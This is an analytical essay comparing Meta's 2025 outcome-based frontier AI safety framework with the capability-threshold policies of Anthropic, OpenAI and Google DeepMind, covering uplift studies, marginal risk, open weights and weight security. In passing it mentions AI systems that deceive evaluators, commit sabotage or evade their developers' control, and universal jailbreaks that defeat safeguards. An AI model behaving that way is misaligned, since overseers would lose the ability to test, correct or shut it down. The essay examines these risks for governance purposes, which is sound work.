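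The line between high and critical is also less clear than the table suggests, because Meta defined some scenarios by cost, such as breaking into a well-protected network for much less than criminals charge for the same service. A model that only makes an existing kind of attack cheaper might look like a case of significant uplift, but it could be critical if the saving is large enough to complete the scenario.

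### How a critical model could become a high-risk one

Even a critical finding did not necessarily end a project. Because each threat scenario covers only part of the path to a catastrophe, a model could get people through a whole scenario and still leave them unable to cause the outcome. Whenever a model appeared to uniquely enable a scenario, Meta would pause development and take the following steps:

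1. Add safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate, as far as possible.
2. Run a threat-modelling exercise to find out whether anything else still prevents the catastrophic outcome.
3. If something does, add it to the framework as a new threat scenario and assess the model again.
4. If nothing does, keep looking for safeguards, and do not develop the model further until adequate ones exist.

In step 3, the model could move down to the high level in the revised framework, and Meta could resume work on it. Meta still could not release it without reducing the risk to moderate.

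This is a reasonable way to correct a scenario that proves too narrow. For example, a group that can follow a difficult laboratory procedure may still be unable to obtain the materials. But people looking for one more barrier will often find one, and Meta's staff would be looking while the company's own project was on hold. Meta did not limit how many times it could repeat these steps or require an independent reviewer to confirm that a new barrier was real.

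Stelling and colleagues nevertheless found that Meta was the only one of the twelve companies with both a clear commitment to halt development and a clear way of deciding when to do so. They gave it half marks on this criterion, the joint highest score. They wanted Meta to give more detail on how it would stop development and to set conditions for withdrawing a model after release. They suggested that Meta had left out such conditions because of its open-source approach.

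The words "in the planned deployment" in the table also matter for open weights, because Meta could filter and monitor use only on its own servers. The same model could therefore count as critical if Meta planned to publish the weights but not if it planned a closed release.

### Judgement instead of numbers

Meta set no numerical limits, either for sufficient performance on an enabling capability or for "significant" uplift. It explained in two footnotes that evaluation methods were not yet good enough to provide definitive metrics. Experts, including outsiders where appropriate, would weigh the evidence, and senior decision-makers would approve the final assessment of uplift.

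Meta's explanation has some merit. It had no fixed set of tests and expected to replace the tests it used as models improved, so any fixed score might soon have become meaningless. Stelling and colleagues replied that Meta should still publish its current tests and limits, even if the limits were conservative estimates to be improved later. They gave Meta zero for quantitative thresholds, though eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

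Meta did better on risk analysis and evaluation as a whole, scoring 27%, one point behind OpenAI and well above the median of 17%. One reason was that it described the outcomes it wanted to prevent more specifically than other companies did. The scores compare written policies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so even the best were low.

Without numbers, outsiders cannot predict Meta's decisions or easily tell whether it has followed its own rule. Comparing companies is also difficult because developers differ substantially in how they turn thresholds into tests, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a paper on how much models help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that one company clears could fail another's tests, even if their policies use similar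 words.

### Weighing the benefits

In a separate section on benefits, Meta argued that a developer should consider what society gains from a model as well as what could go wrong. It cited scientific research as a benefit that is clearly real but very hard to measure. Benefits and risks also emerge gradually and at different times, and people disagree about how much a given economic gain matters. Meta therefore offered no formula for weighing benefits against risks. It wanted to choose safeguards that dealt with significant risks without destroying the benefits the model was built to provide.

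The policy is unclear about when benefits could affect a release. In section 3.3, Meta wrote that it would consider both risks and benefits when deciding how to develop and release models below the critical threshold. High-risk models are below that threshold, but Meta also labelled them "do not release", which would be only a default if benefits could justify an exception.

The stricter reading seems more likely because the table and the section on evaluation both rule out releasing a high-risk model, and neither mentions an exception for a very useful one. Benefits could still influence whether Meta kept working on such a model and which safeguards it chose to reduce the risk to moderate.

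It is also unclear whether Meta could put a high-risk model into its own products. In the appendix, Meta counted use in its products as a form of release, which the high-risk label would forbid, but in the evaluation section it ruled out only external release. The rule that only a core research team may use a high-risk model suggests that the ban covered Meta's products too, since Facebook or WhatsApp could not offer a model under that limit.

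### A worked example

Suppose Meta is training a model that is good at biology and plans to publish its weights. The numbers in this example are invented. The relevant outcome is the first of the framework's chemical and biological outcomes, in which people with low or moderate skill obtain known weapons. In the threat scenario, a small group of them learns enough to succeed at complex laboratory work.

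Meta listed three example enabling capabilities for this scenario: graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, PhD-level proficiency in the relevant speciality, and the ability to summarise technical material for non-experts. At the first checkpoint, the model scores 80 out of 100 on general knowledge, 35 on the speciality and 90 on summarising. Meta's experts decide that scores of about 70 on all three would be worrying. The speciality score is well below that, so training continues. Near the end of training, it has risen to 75, and Meta decides to run an uplift study.

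The testers recruit 200 volunteers with little laboratory experience and give them a harmless exercise in five stages that requires similar general skills. Half of them form the control group and can use textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. The other half can also use the new model. The table shows three results the study might produce:

| Group | Average stages completed, out of 5 | People who finish all 5, out of 100 | Level |
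|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 1.0 | 0 | None |
| New model, result A | 1.1 | 0 | Moderate |
| New model, result B | 2.5 | 0 | High |
| New model, result C | 4.6 | 60 | Critical |

With result A, the difference is so small that it could easily be due to chance. The model gives no significant uplift, so Meta can publish the weights.

With result B, volunteers using the model complete two and a half times as many stages as those without it, but nobody finishes the exercise. The model gives significant uplift without enabling the scenario, so Meta keeps it within a core research team and adds safeguards. If a second study gives result A, Meta rates the model as moderate risk and can release it. For an open-weight release, the second study would have to account for people who remove the safeguards after downloading the model.

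With result C, sixty people finish the exercise and nobody in the control group does. If Meta cannot find safeguards that would work for published weights, it rates the model's risk as critical and stops development. Meta then looks for other barriers and finds that a real group would still need restricted materials. It adds a scenario about obtaining them, tests the model and finds that the model does not help with this step. The risk rating drops to high, so Meta can resume development but still cannot publish the weights. If Meta had found no further barrier, development would have remained stopped.

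Many real results would be harder to classify. If the volunteers completed 1.5 stages on average, they would do 50% better than the control group, but most would still fail early. Meta's senior staff would have to decide whether that was significant.

The risk level can also change even if the model stays the same. Suppose the study gives result B, but another developer publishes an equally good model before Meta decides. If Meta repeats the study, the control group can use the rival model and will also complete about 2.5 stages. Meta's model now gives no uplift over existing resources, so it drops from high to moderate and Meta can publish it, even though the volunteers who use it can do as much as before.

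## Why did Meta set its thresholds by outcomes rather than capabilities?

Most developers with a safety framework use capability thresholds, which are triggered by what a model can do. In 2025 Meta chose outcome-based thresholds, which depend on how far a model would help bring about a specified catastrophe. Meta gave four reasons, and open weights were not among them. But the choice is important for open release because it allows Meta to publish a very capable model as long as some other obstacle would still keep users from causing the catastrophe.

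### Meta's reasons

Meta based its thresholds on harmful outcomes because people can use the same capability to help or to harm, and in many fields. A model that finds software flaws is useful both to the engineer who repairs a program and to the criminal who breaks into it, so limiting that capability affects both.

Meta also expected thresholds based on outcomes to last longer than thresholds based on capabilities. Models change every few months, so a list of worrying capabilities soon goes out of date, but a company that wants to keep chemical weapons away from novices this year will still want to in ten years. Meta hoped that using outcomes would give it "a precise and somewhat durable set of thresholds", though it expected to add or remove outcomes as it learned more.

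Starting from outcomes also let Meta concentrate on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and spend less time on theoretical risks from abilities its models might never have. Another reason was to avoid "over-ascribing risk" to a model because of one capability, since that could hinder useful models that posed no catastrophic risk.

The Frontier Model Forum sees a similar trade-off. It considers capabilities a proxy for risk that is easier to measure than risk itself, but developers who rely on them may miss how people will use a system after release. It thought outcome-based thresholds could become a link between capabilities and risk. This only weakly supports Meta's position, because the Forum's description of outcome-based thresholds cites Meta's own statement.

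The complaint about over-ascribing risk does not apply to every company that sets capability thresholds. The thresholds that METR found in its first review, in August 2024, already referred to harms, such as a model's potential to help people develop biological weapons. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), developers typically use two thresholds in sequence. The first identifies abilities that could enable extreme harm without further safeguards, and the second determines whether training or deployment is acceptable. A developer that works this way does not treat a capability alone as proof of danger. Meta acknowledged that some approaches included examples of how people could turn capabilities into weapons.

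A better argument for Meta's choice is that capability thresholds can hide a judgement about risk. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, warned that capability tests do not necessarily replace estimates of risk and can build in an unstated tolerance for it. For example, a company that sets its limit at PhD-level biology has decided that a slightly weaker model is acceptable, but the limit alone does not explain why. An outcome-based threshold requires the company to describe the harm and a route to it, and outsiders can then dispute both.

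However, Meta did not always keep outcomes separate from capabilities. Its second cyber outcome, in which an AI system finds and exploits critical flaws in popular software, was nearly the same as the enabling capability it gave as an example, finding and exploiting flaws reliably in complex, real-world code, so this threshold was close to a capability threshold. In the April 2026 framework, Meta added an actual harm, "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", to this outcome. It also reworded the other two cyber outcomes but left two of the three chemical and biological ones almost unchanged. The chemical and biological outcomes were therefore much more stable than the cyber ones, though fourteen months is a short time to judge by.

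### Why outcomes suit open weights

If a model crosses a capability threshold, a developer that keeps the weights private can often still sell access with tighter filters and monitoring. Meta loses that option when it publishes the weights, so for an open-weight release a threshold is closer to a yes-or-no decision on whether to publish. If Meta had set its limit at PhD-level biology, it would probably have had to stop publishing its best models once they reached that level, even if making a weapon was still hard.

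Under an outcome-based threshold, Meta can also count barriers outside the model, such as an attacker's lack of money, materials or a laboratory. Suppose a model has PhD-level knowledge of biology, but novices who use it keep failing at the practical work. Meta could find that the model gives them no significant uplift and release its weights. Meta never presented its approach as a way to keep releasing weights, so the link between the two is an inference from how the rule works.

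Meta has more reason than closed developers to want a threshold that distinguishes a knowledgeable model from a dangerous one. A closed developer can respond to an unnecessary alarm by adding some filtering, but the same alarm could stop Meta's whole release. Missing a real danger is also worse for Meta, because it cannot withdraw the weights. Counting barriers outside the model reduces unnecessary alarms, but each barrier Meta relies on adds an assumption that could be wrong.

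### Two developers with equally capable models

The word "uniquely", which the Center for AI Policy questioned, causes a problem when two developers have equally capable models. Suppose developers A and B each build a model that can take a group of novices through an entire threat scenario, and no earlier model can. If both publish their models, neither model uniquely enables the scenario, because the novices could use the other one instead, even though the two developers have together made the scenario possible.

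Whether the rule fails in practice depends on what people can already use when A makes its decision:

- **Neither model is public.** If A runs an uplift study, the control group has nothing comparable, so A finds a large effect and withholds its model. If B does the same, B withholds its model too, and the rule works.
- **B has already published.** The control group can use B's model, so A's adds little and A can publish.
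- **B sells filtered access.** Meta did not explain whether a model like this counts as an existing resource. If the control group uses B's service as the public does, the filters will probably block much of the help, and A's model will still look dangerous. If A only compares the two models' abilities, its own will look ordinary.
- **B is expected to publish next month.** A could read Meta's definition of the critical level as a forecast and conclude that holding back would make no lasting difference. B could be reasoning about A in the same way.

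Two developers can therefore avoid the problem if both follow the rule carefully, but the rule fails as soon as one developer ignores it. In effect, the least cautious developer with a competitive model determines what the others can publish.

This situation is already common. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risk. The Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 performed comparably, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The best open and closed models scored within five points of the estimated score of human experts.

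By October 2026, Meta did not lead even in open weights. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) counted more than twenty Chinese open-weight models that would have been better than the best Western ones if not for two American releases that week, one of them Muse Spark Open. He judged the American models to be behind even with those releases. These rankings measure general ability, so Meta's model could still be unusually good at something dangerous, but under the 2025 wording it would be hard to show that the model uniquely enabled anything.

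Meta's defenders can reply, as Meta does about Chinese labs, that withholding a model achieves little if an equally good one is free. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a release adds to what existing tools and models already make possible. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a research review backed by about thirty governments, recommends considering marginal risk so that restrictions are proportional to the risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also treats the added risk as minimal if an open model only repeats capabilities that are already cheap and easy to obtain. On this view, blocking the second of two equally capable models would deprive honest users of a product and barely hinder an attacker.

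This reply depends on someone measuring the added risk. According to the same 2026 paper, most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives. A developer may therefore know that its model performs about as well as a rival's on general benchmarks, but not whether it is better at the one step where attackers usually fail. A second model may also be cheaper to run or easier to modify, and both could matter under Meta's cyber scenarios, which are partly about cost.

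The Center for AI Policy also asked whether a model could uniquely enable a weapon that a small group of human experts could already design. In Meta's scenarios for its first chemical and biological outcome, it could, because the attackers have low or moderate skill and experts' abilities do not help them. The answer is less clear for the other two outcomes, where the attackers are experts themselves.

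### A baseline that rises with each release

The same comparison causes a more gradual problem when models improve step by step. Meta measured uplift against existing AI models as well as other resources, so every published model becomes part of the baseline for the next one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 out of 100 novices can complete a dangerous task with only textbooks and the internet, and that Meta considers a gain of more than 10 novices significant. Each new open model helps 8 more of them succeed.

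| Open release | Novices who succeed, out of 100 | Gain over the previous baseline | Gain over textbooks and the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13 | 8 | 8 |
| Second | 21 | 8 | 16 |
| Third | 29 | 8 | 24 |
| Fourth | 37 | 8 | 32 |
| Fifth | 45 | 8 | 40 |

Each release's gain stays below the limit of 10, so Meta can publish all five. By the fifth, 45 novices succeed, nine times as many as at the start. If Meta had always compared its models with textbooks and the internet, it would have stopped at the second release. It also could not have published the fifth model without the first four, because a gain of 40 is over the limit. A company can therefore reach a level through frequent small releases that it could not reach in one.

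Meta's list of outcomes had a similar weakness. If open models gradually made an outcome achievable, the outcome would no longer meet the "net new" criterion, and Meta had written that it might remove outcomes that no longer qualified. If it did, it would no longer have to test later models for that outcome, even though the danger had become real. In April 2026 Meta changed the criterion to leave general-purpose AI out of the comparison.

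Each step in the table can fairly be called sensible. When Meta considers the fifth model, the fourth is already public, and withholding the fifth would prevent only 8 more successes. Meta may also have published none of the earlier models, in which case it is hard to blame the company for a baseline that others raised. But every developer can reason this way at every step, which leaves none of them responsible for the total.

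The *International AI Safety Report* compares this to boiling a frog slowly and proposes that companies or regulators set a stable level of tolerable risk before measuring marginal risk. In the example, they might decide that no more than 20 novices in 100 should ever be able to complete the task. The first model would pass and the second would not, although each adds only 8 novices. But once a rival has published the second model, Meta cannot bring the number back within that limit by withholding its own. A government might be able to, for instance by restricting materials.

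Better defences can also slow the rise. If new controls on materials stopped 8 more novices between releases, the number would fall back to 5 each time and never exceed 13. Meta's approach would then be reasonably safe. It is much less safe if defenders improve as slowly as the organisations that left known security flaws unrepaired in the autumn of 2026.

The baseline rises because Meta's definitions of uplift and net new outcomes compare models with whatever else exists. Outcome thresholds don't require this comparison, so Meta could have kept its six outcomes and measured every model against a fixed baseline without AI. A developer with capability thresholds would have the same problem if it relaxed them whenever a rival caught up.

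### Predicting what people will do with weights later

Meta also had to judge outcomes that might occur long after a release. Its testers prepared a version of the model that accounted for "the tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem" that an attacker might use. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use other programs and work through long tasks. Meta considered capabilities, such as automated AI research, that might make later improvements easier. But people who download the weights can combine them with tools that did not exist when Meta tested the model.

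Suppose Meta releases a model that explains a dangerous laboratory procedure well, and does so because novices still cannot carry out the procedure. Two years later, a company starts selling a cheap robotic laboratory that follows written instructions. The barrier Meta relied on is now gone, even though the model's weights are the same. Meta's list of outcomes may not need to change, but its assessment of a particular model holds only while the barriers it relied on remain.

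A capability threshold is less exposed to this problem because whether a model can explain the procedure depends much less on the rest of the world. A company that had refused to publish a model with that skill would not have needed to predict the robotic laboratory. Capability thresholds still have the problem to some degree, because better scaffolding and further training can reveal abilities that the original tests missed.

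Some of these changes are hard to foresee even over a few months. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model. If users can still get around the model's safeguards, its better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and further fine-tuning can weaken those safeguards even more. The paper concludes that a comparison made at release does not show how much harm may follow.

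Meta planned to watch how people used its models and to work on better ways of monitoring open models after release. It also wrote that it might re-evaluate some models when it revised its framework. Once a model's weights were published, these steps could improve only Meta's decisions about later models.

One good reply on Meta's behalf is that old models matter less over time, since an attacker in 2028 will probably choose a 2028 model over one Meta published in 2026. That is true as long as someone keeps publishing better models, so this reply relies on marginal risk again. Another good reply is that nobody can forecast these outcomes well, whichever threshold they choose. The Frontier Model Forum notes that aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data and understand how aircraft fail, while AI developers have neither.

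Hard-to-forecast outcomes call for caution when a decision is permanent. Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with enough margin to allow for errors in estimating risks and safeguards. Meta could have left such a margin by refusing to publish a model when only one barrier remained, or by discounting barriers that technology was likely to remove. The 2025 framework had no such margin, though Meta's experts could have applied one case by case.

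### What the outcomes left out

Some of the six outcomes were also very demanding. The first cyber outcome involved a network that followed best security practice, but many real networks are much easier to attack. A model that automated attacks on thousands of badly protected hospitals could do enormous damage without coming near this outcome.

Meta could reply that criminals can already break into badly protected networks, so these attacks were not net new, and that the framework covered only catastrophic risks and was one part of its wider AI governance. The framework would also have blocked a model that gave significant uplift towards the scenario. These are reasonable points, but skill at attacking weak networks may not count as progress towards attacking strong ones, and scale can turn an ordinary crime into a catastrophe. The April 2026 version of the scenario refers to security practices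 typical for the kind of network under attack, which suggests that Meta saw the problem.

Meta was vague about safeguards in the 2025 framework. It gave four examples, which were fine-tuning, misuse filtering and response protocols, sanctions screening and blocking by location, and staged release, but did not explain how effective any of them had to be. Meta's best defence is that the right safeguards depend on the model and the type of release, so a fixed list would not have been much use. This defence is stronger for closed models than for open ones, because only fine-tuning changes the weights that people download. Since Meta could release a high-risk model once safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate, it needed to be most specific about the safeguards that would still work after the weights were published.

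Because a critical rating depended on the planned deployment, Meta could also avoid the rule on stopping development by planning a narrower release. This may be good for the public, since the dangerous version stays private, but it means the rule would rarely have applied to a company willing to keep its model closed.

The Center for AI Policy criticized Meta more broadly for considering only misuse. The group found it strange to ignore how AI agents might cause a catastrophe when experts expected agents to be a major trend in 2025. It praised Meta for considering both state and non-state attackers, but every scenario in the framework began with a person who wanted to do harm. None involved a model evading its developer's control, although Meta mentioned that deception could make test results unreliable.

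Meta's first version left out loss of control partly because of its method. In early 2025 it was difficult to describe a route to a loss of control that testers could simulate, as Meta's criteria required. Concentrating on risks it could test was defensible for a first version, and Meta had said it might add new areas of risk. When it added loss of control in April 2026, it largely gave up starting from the final harm for this risk. It looked at whether developers could still evaluate an AI system before deployment and monitor it in operation. It did not try to list the possible catastrophes, because many of them might not be foreseeable.

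Meta also wrote in the April 2026 framework that a loss of control might be about equally likely with any type of deployment, including use only by its own staff. If so, leaving it out in 2025 did not particularly favour open release. Meta defined loss of control as people being unable to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, or feasibly regain the ability to do so. The type of deployment still affects how Meta could respond, because shutting down a published model would require the cooperation of everyone who had a copy.

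## How do developers of closed models set and defend their limits?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds, an approach Meta criticised in 2025 without naming the companies that had adopted it. All three keep the weights of their best models private, so when a model crosses a threshold they usually add protections, while Meta might not release the model at all.

The companies revise these policies often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, is the ninth version since September 2023. In December 2025, METR compared Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework with Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and either policy may have changed since.

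| Policy | Kind of threshold | What crossing it triggers | Weight security and open release | Reason offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, February 2025 | Outcome-based: how far a model would help someone carry out a threat scenario | High: no release until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. Critical: development stops | Restricted access at high and critical; at moderate, security depends on the release strategy | A capability alone does not show that a model can cause harm |
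| Anthropic, July 2026 | Capability: two thresholds for weapons, one for misaligned AI, one for automated research | Planned safeguards and a public account of the remaining risk; no automatic pause | Protection against theft from the lower weapons threshold up; no mention of open release | Overall risk depends on many developers, so one company cannot control it alone |
| OpenAI, Version 2 | Capability: High and Critical | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: safeguards during development too | Security controls from High up | High capabilities add to existing routes to severe harm; critical ones could open new routes |
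| Google DeepMind, Version 3.0 | Capability: "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment | Safeguards, and a review of the risk before launch | A recommended level of security for each threshold | These are the least a model would need to be able to do to cause severe harm |

Two of Anthropic's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon of catastrophic potential and use it. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists who know how to develop a new chemical or biological weapon with effects at least as bad as those of COVID-19. The third threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly commit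 sabotage, making a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. None of the four covers cyberattacks, which account for three of Meta's six outcomes.

OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry also concerns novices and known threats. A model reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could make a biological threat without human help once connected to the right equipment. Google DeepMind covers the widest range of risks of the three, including harmful manipulation.

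### Protecting the weights

Under all three policies, a company must protect a sufficiently capable model from theft. OpenAI requires security controls for any model that reaches High, including during development. Google DeepMind explained in the February 2025 version of its framework that such controls are needed because people who obtain the weights may be able to remove the safeguards and use any dangerous abilities the model has.

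Anthropic starts with precautions against opportunistic theft at its lower weapons threshold. For its higher weapons threshold and for automated research, it recommends security roughly at SL4, the fourth of five levels on a scale devised by RAND, a US research organisation. RAND designed SL4 to withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers. Under the security plans Anthropic published in October 2024, which appear in its public policy history (Anthropic, 2026), several people would have to authorise access to the weights, staff would have only temporary access, and fake weights would help expose intruders.

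A company cannot protect weights that anyone can download, so a policy that requires protection above some level of capability rules out publishing the weights at that level. This is an inference, because Anthropic's policy never mentions open-weight release. Anthropic has also loosened the requirement, and now recommends SL4 to the whole industry instead of committing to it alone. But it still commits to maintaining its existing ASL-3 protections, which apply at the lower weapons threshold. These include security controls and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Someone running a downloaded copy could leave the classifiers out.

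In May 2025 Anthropic made a minor change to ASL-3, deciding that its security at this level did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the threat came from large numbers of people having an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. An open-weight release creates the same situation without a jailbreak or theft if users can strip out the model's safeguards.

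Meta's 2025 framework also restricted access to dangerous models, but it differed from the closed developers' frameworks mainly in how safeguards affected a model's classification. Meta could add safeguards to a high-risk model until it counted as moderate risk. Its security measures would then "depend on the release strategy", and if Meta chose to publish the model, there would be nothing left to secure.

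Under OpenAI's Version 2, safeguards can make a High model acceptable to deploy, but the model stays High and OpenAI must still protect its weights. Google DeepMind likewise defines its thresholds by the risk a model may pose "absent mitigation measures". Suppose a model knows enough to help a novice make a known biological weapon, and its developer trains it to refuse until testers can get almost no help from it. OpenAI could sell access to this model but would have to protect its weights, while Meta could classify it as moderate and publish the weights.

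Meta had a precedent for judging models after safeguards. When it published its framework, OpenAI was still using an earlier policy, which METR quoted in March 2025. Under that policy, OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. But unlike Meta, OpenAI based security on the score before safeguards, so it would still have protected the weights of a model that was dangerous without them.

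Meta's best answer is that it designed its tests around the planned release. If users could easily undo the refusal training, a proper test should show this, and the model would keep its "high" risk rating. With accurate tests, the two approaches would often keep the same models private. But the closed developers' rule also protects the public when the tests are wrong, which matters more for open weights because nobody can reverse their release.

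These limits do not ban open weights, and OpenAI itself published gpt-oss-120b. A company with capability thresholds can release the weights of any model below them, but as models improve, fewer of its best models will fall below them. This hurts researchers and businesses that need the weights because they cannot do their work through an API.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a more general reason for relying on the developer. He wrote that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place". He was not discussing open weights, but his point is harder to apply to them, because whoever downloads a model can decide which safeguards to keep.

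### Do capability thresholds misdescribe risk?

Meta complained that a capability-based limit can make a harmless model look dangerous. That would be a fair criticism of a policy that only listed worrying skills, but none of the three closed developers has such a policy.

Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets each threshold at the minimum capabilities the model would need to cause that harm. Meta's method was very similar. OpenAI also maintains a threat model for each category of risk, which an internal safety group reviews and approves.

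All three companies consider uplift too. OpenAI's High threshold for biology requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, meaning help they could not otherwise get. Google DeepMind asks whether a model would add to the expected harm in a set of reference scenarios, so it has to judge how likely and how severe the harm would be. Anthropic's policy in early 2025 compared what attackers could do with and without the model, assuming they had funding and up to a year but no specialist knowledge. Its current policy also concerns uplift, since a model that helps people "significantly" must help them more than something else would.

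Anthropic goes further in the reports it now publishes every three to six months. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) makes a series of claims about misaligned AI, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Other claims concern how likely Anthropic's safeguards are to prevent a catastrophe. Outsiders can dispute each of these judgements about real-world harm.

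These policies differ from Meta's mainly in the baseline they compare models with. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is based on a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Meta's 2025 baseline rose with each release, whereas small improvements over a fixed baseline can add up until a model crosses the threshold.

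Meta's worry about attributing too much risk to a model does apply to fixed baselines. A new model compared with the tools of 2021 will look dangerous even if it helps novices no more than a free model does.

Meta's criticism is strongest on automated AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. The baseline is the pace Anthropic would expect, or has seen over an extended period, without significant help from AI. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double speed, one year would bring two years of progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

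Anthropic set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because faster research could bring on all the other dangers before anyone was ready. Meta's 2025 criteria would probably have excluded this risk. Faster progress is not itself a catastrophe and does not have to lead to any particular one, so testers could not easily simulate a scenario for it. But Anthropic's threshold has been hard to use. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that showing a model had not reached an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it rewrote the definition in April and again in July.

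In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, as Zinner reported from the company's filing in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Anthropic based this on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen current ones do.

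This episode shows that a capability threshold can depend on judgement as much as Meta's "significant uplift" does. It also weakens the case for Meta's decision to focus on dangers it could already simulate.

Meta was partly right that capability thresholds go out of date. Between METR's March and December 2025 editions, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risks and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons has lasted much better. Its wording is almost the same in 2026 as in 2025, except that it no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons. Meta's biological outcomes also stayed stable, but it soon reworded its cyber outcomes. How long a limit lasts seems to depend more on its subject than on whether the company calls it an outcome or a capability.

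### When competitors are less careful

A fixed limit can leave a careful company holding back a model while its rivals sell something just as dangerous. OpenAI dealt with this in Version 2 by allowing itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind was less specific, writing in its February 2025 version that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

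Anthropic made the largest change. It originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection, but a footnote allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

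On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment with two lists, one of what it plans to do whatever others do and one of what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. It no longer promises to follow the second list alone. It argued that the total risk depends on several developers, and that if one paused while the rest went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the others. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

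The argument depends on what competitors would do during a pause. If they would continue at the same speed, a company that paused would lose its position and achieve little else. If some would also slow down, or if governments would take the pause as a sign of serious danger, it could achieve a good deal. Neither Anthropic nor its critics can know in advance how competitors and governments would respond. But a company that expects to be the most responsible one in the race will find it easy to conclude that it should stay in.

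Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite would keep what had worked while making its decisions more transparent and accountable. The person who led the work argued in *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety efforts. They also denied that the change was a response to high risk from current models or to a recent loss of hope for regulation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both can be right, because a badly designed requirement can still be a promise.

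Anthropic kept some conditional commitments. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors have good protections, it will also delay if it needs to in order to match them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. In the most likely situation, a close race in which some companies are careless, Anthropic will use its own judgement to decide whether to delay.

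If Anthropic relies on a marginal risk argument, it must publish what it knows about its competitors and how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must both explicitly approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small.

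Meta's 2025 framework did not need a competitor clause, and had none, because it counted rivals' models as existing resources. Its limit could therefore relax whenever someone else published a comparable model, without an announcement or special approval. OpenAI and Anthropic can also relax their limits in response to competitors, but they do so through a deliberate step that the public can see. Meta's approach is simpler and avoids the appearance of a broken promise, but outsiders would find it much harder to notice when the limit had moved.

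Under these clauses, an open-weight release can also affect closed developers' rules. If Meta published a model that OpenAI considered high-risk, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's own, OpenAI could consider lowering its requirements. It would still have to keep its safeguards stronger than Meta's, but that would be easy because people can run an open-weight model with no monitoring.

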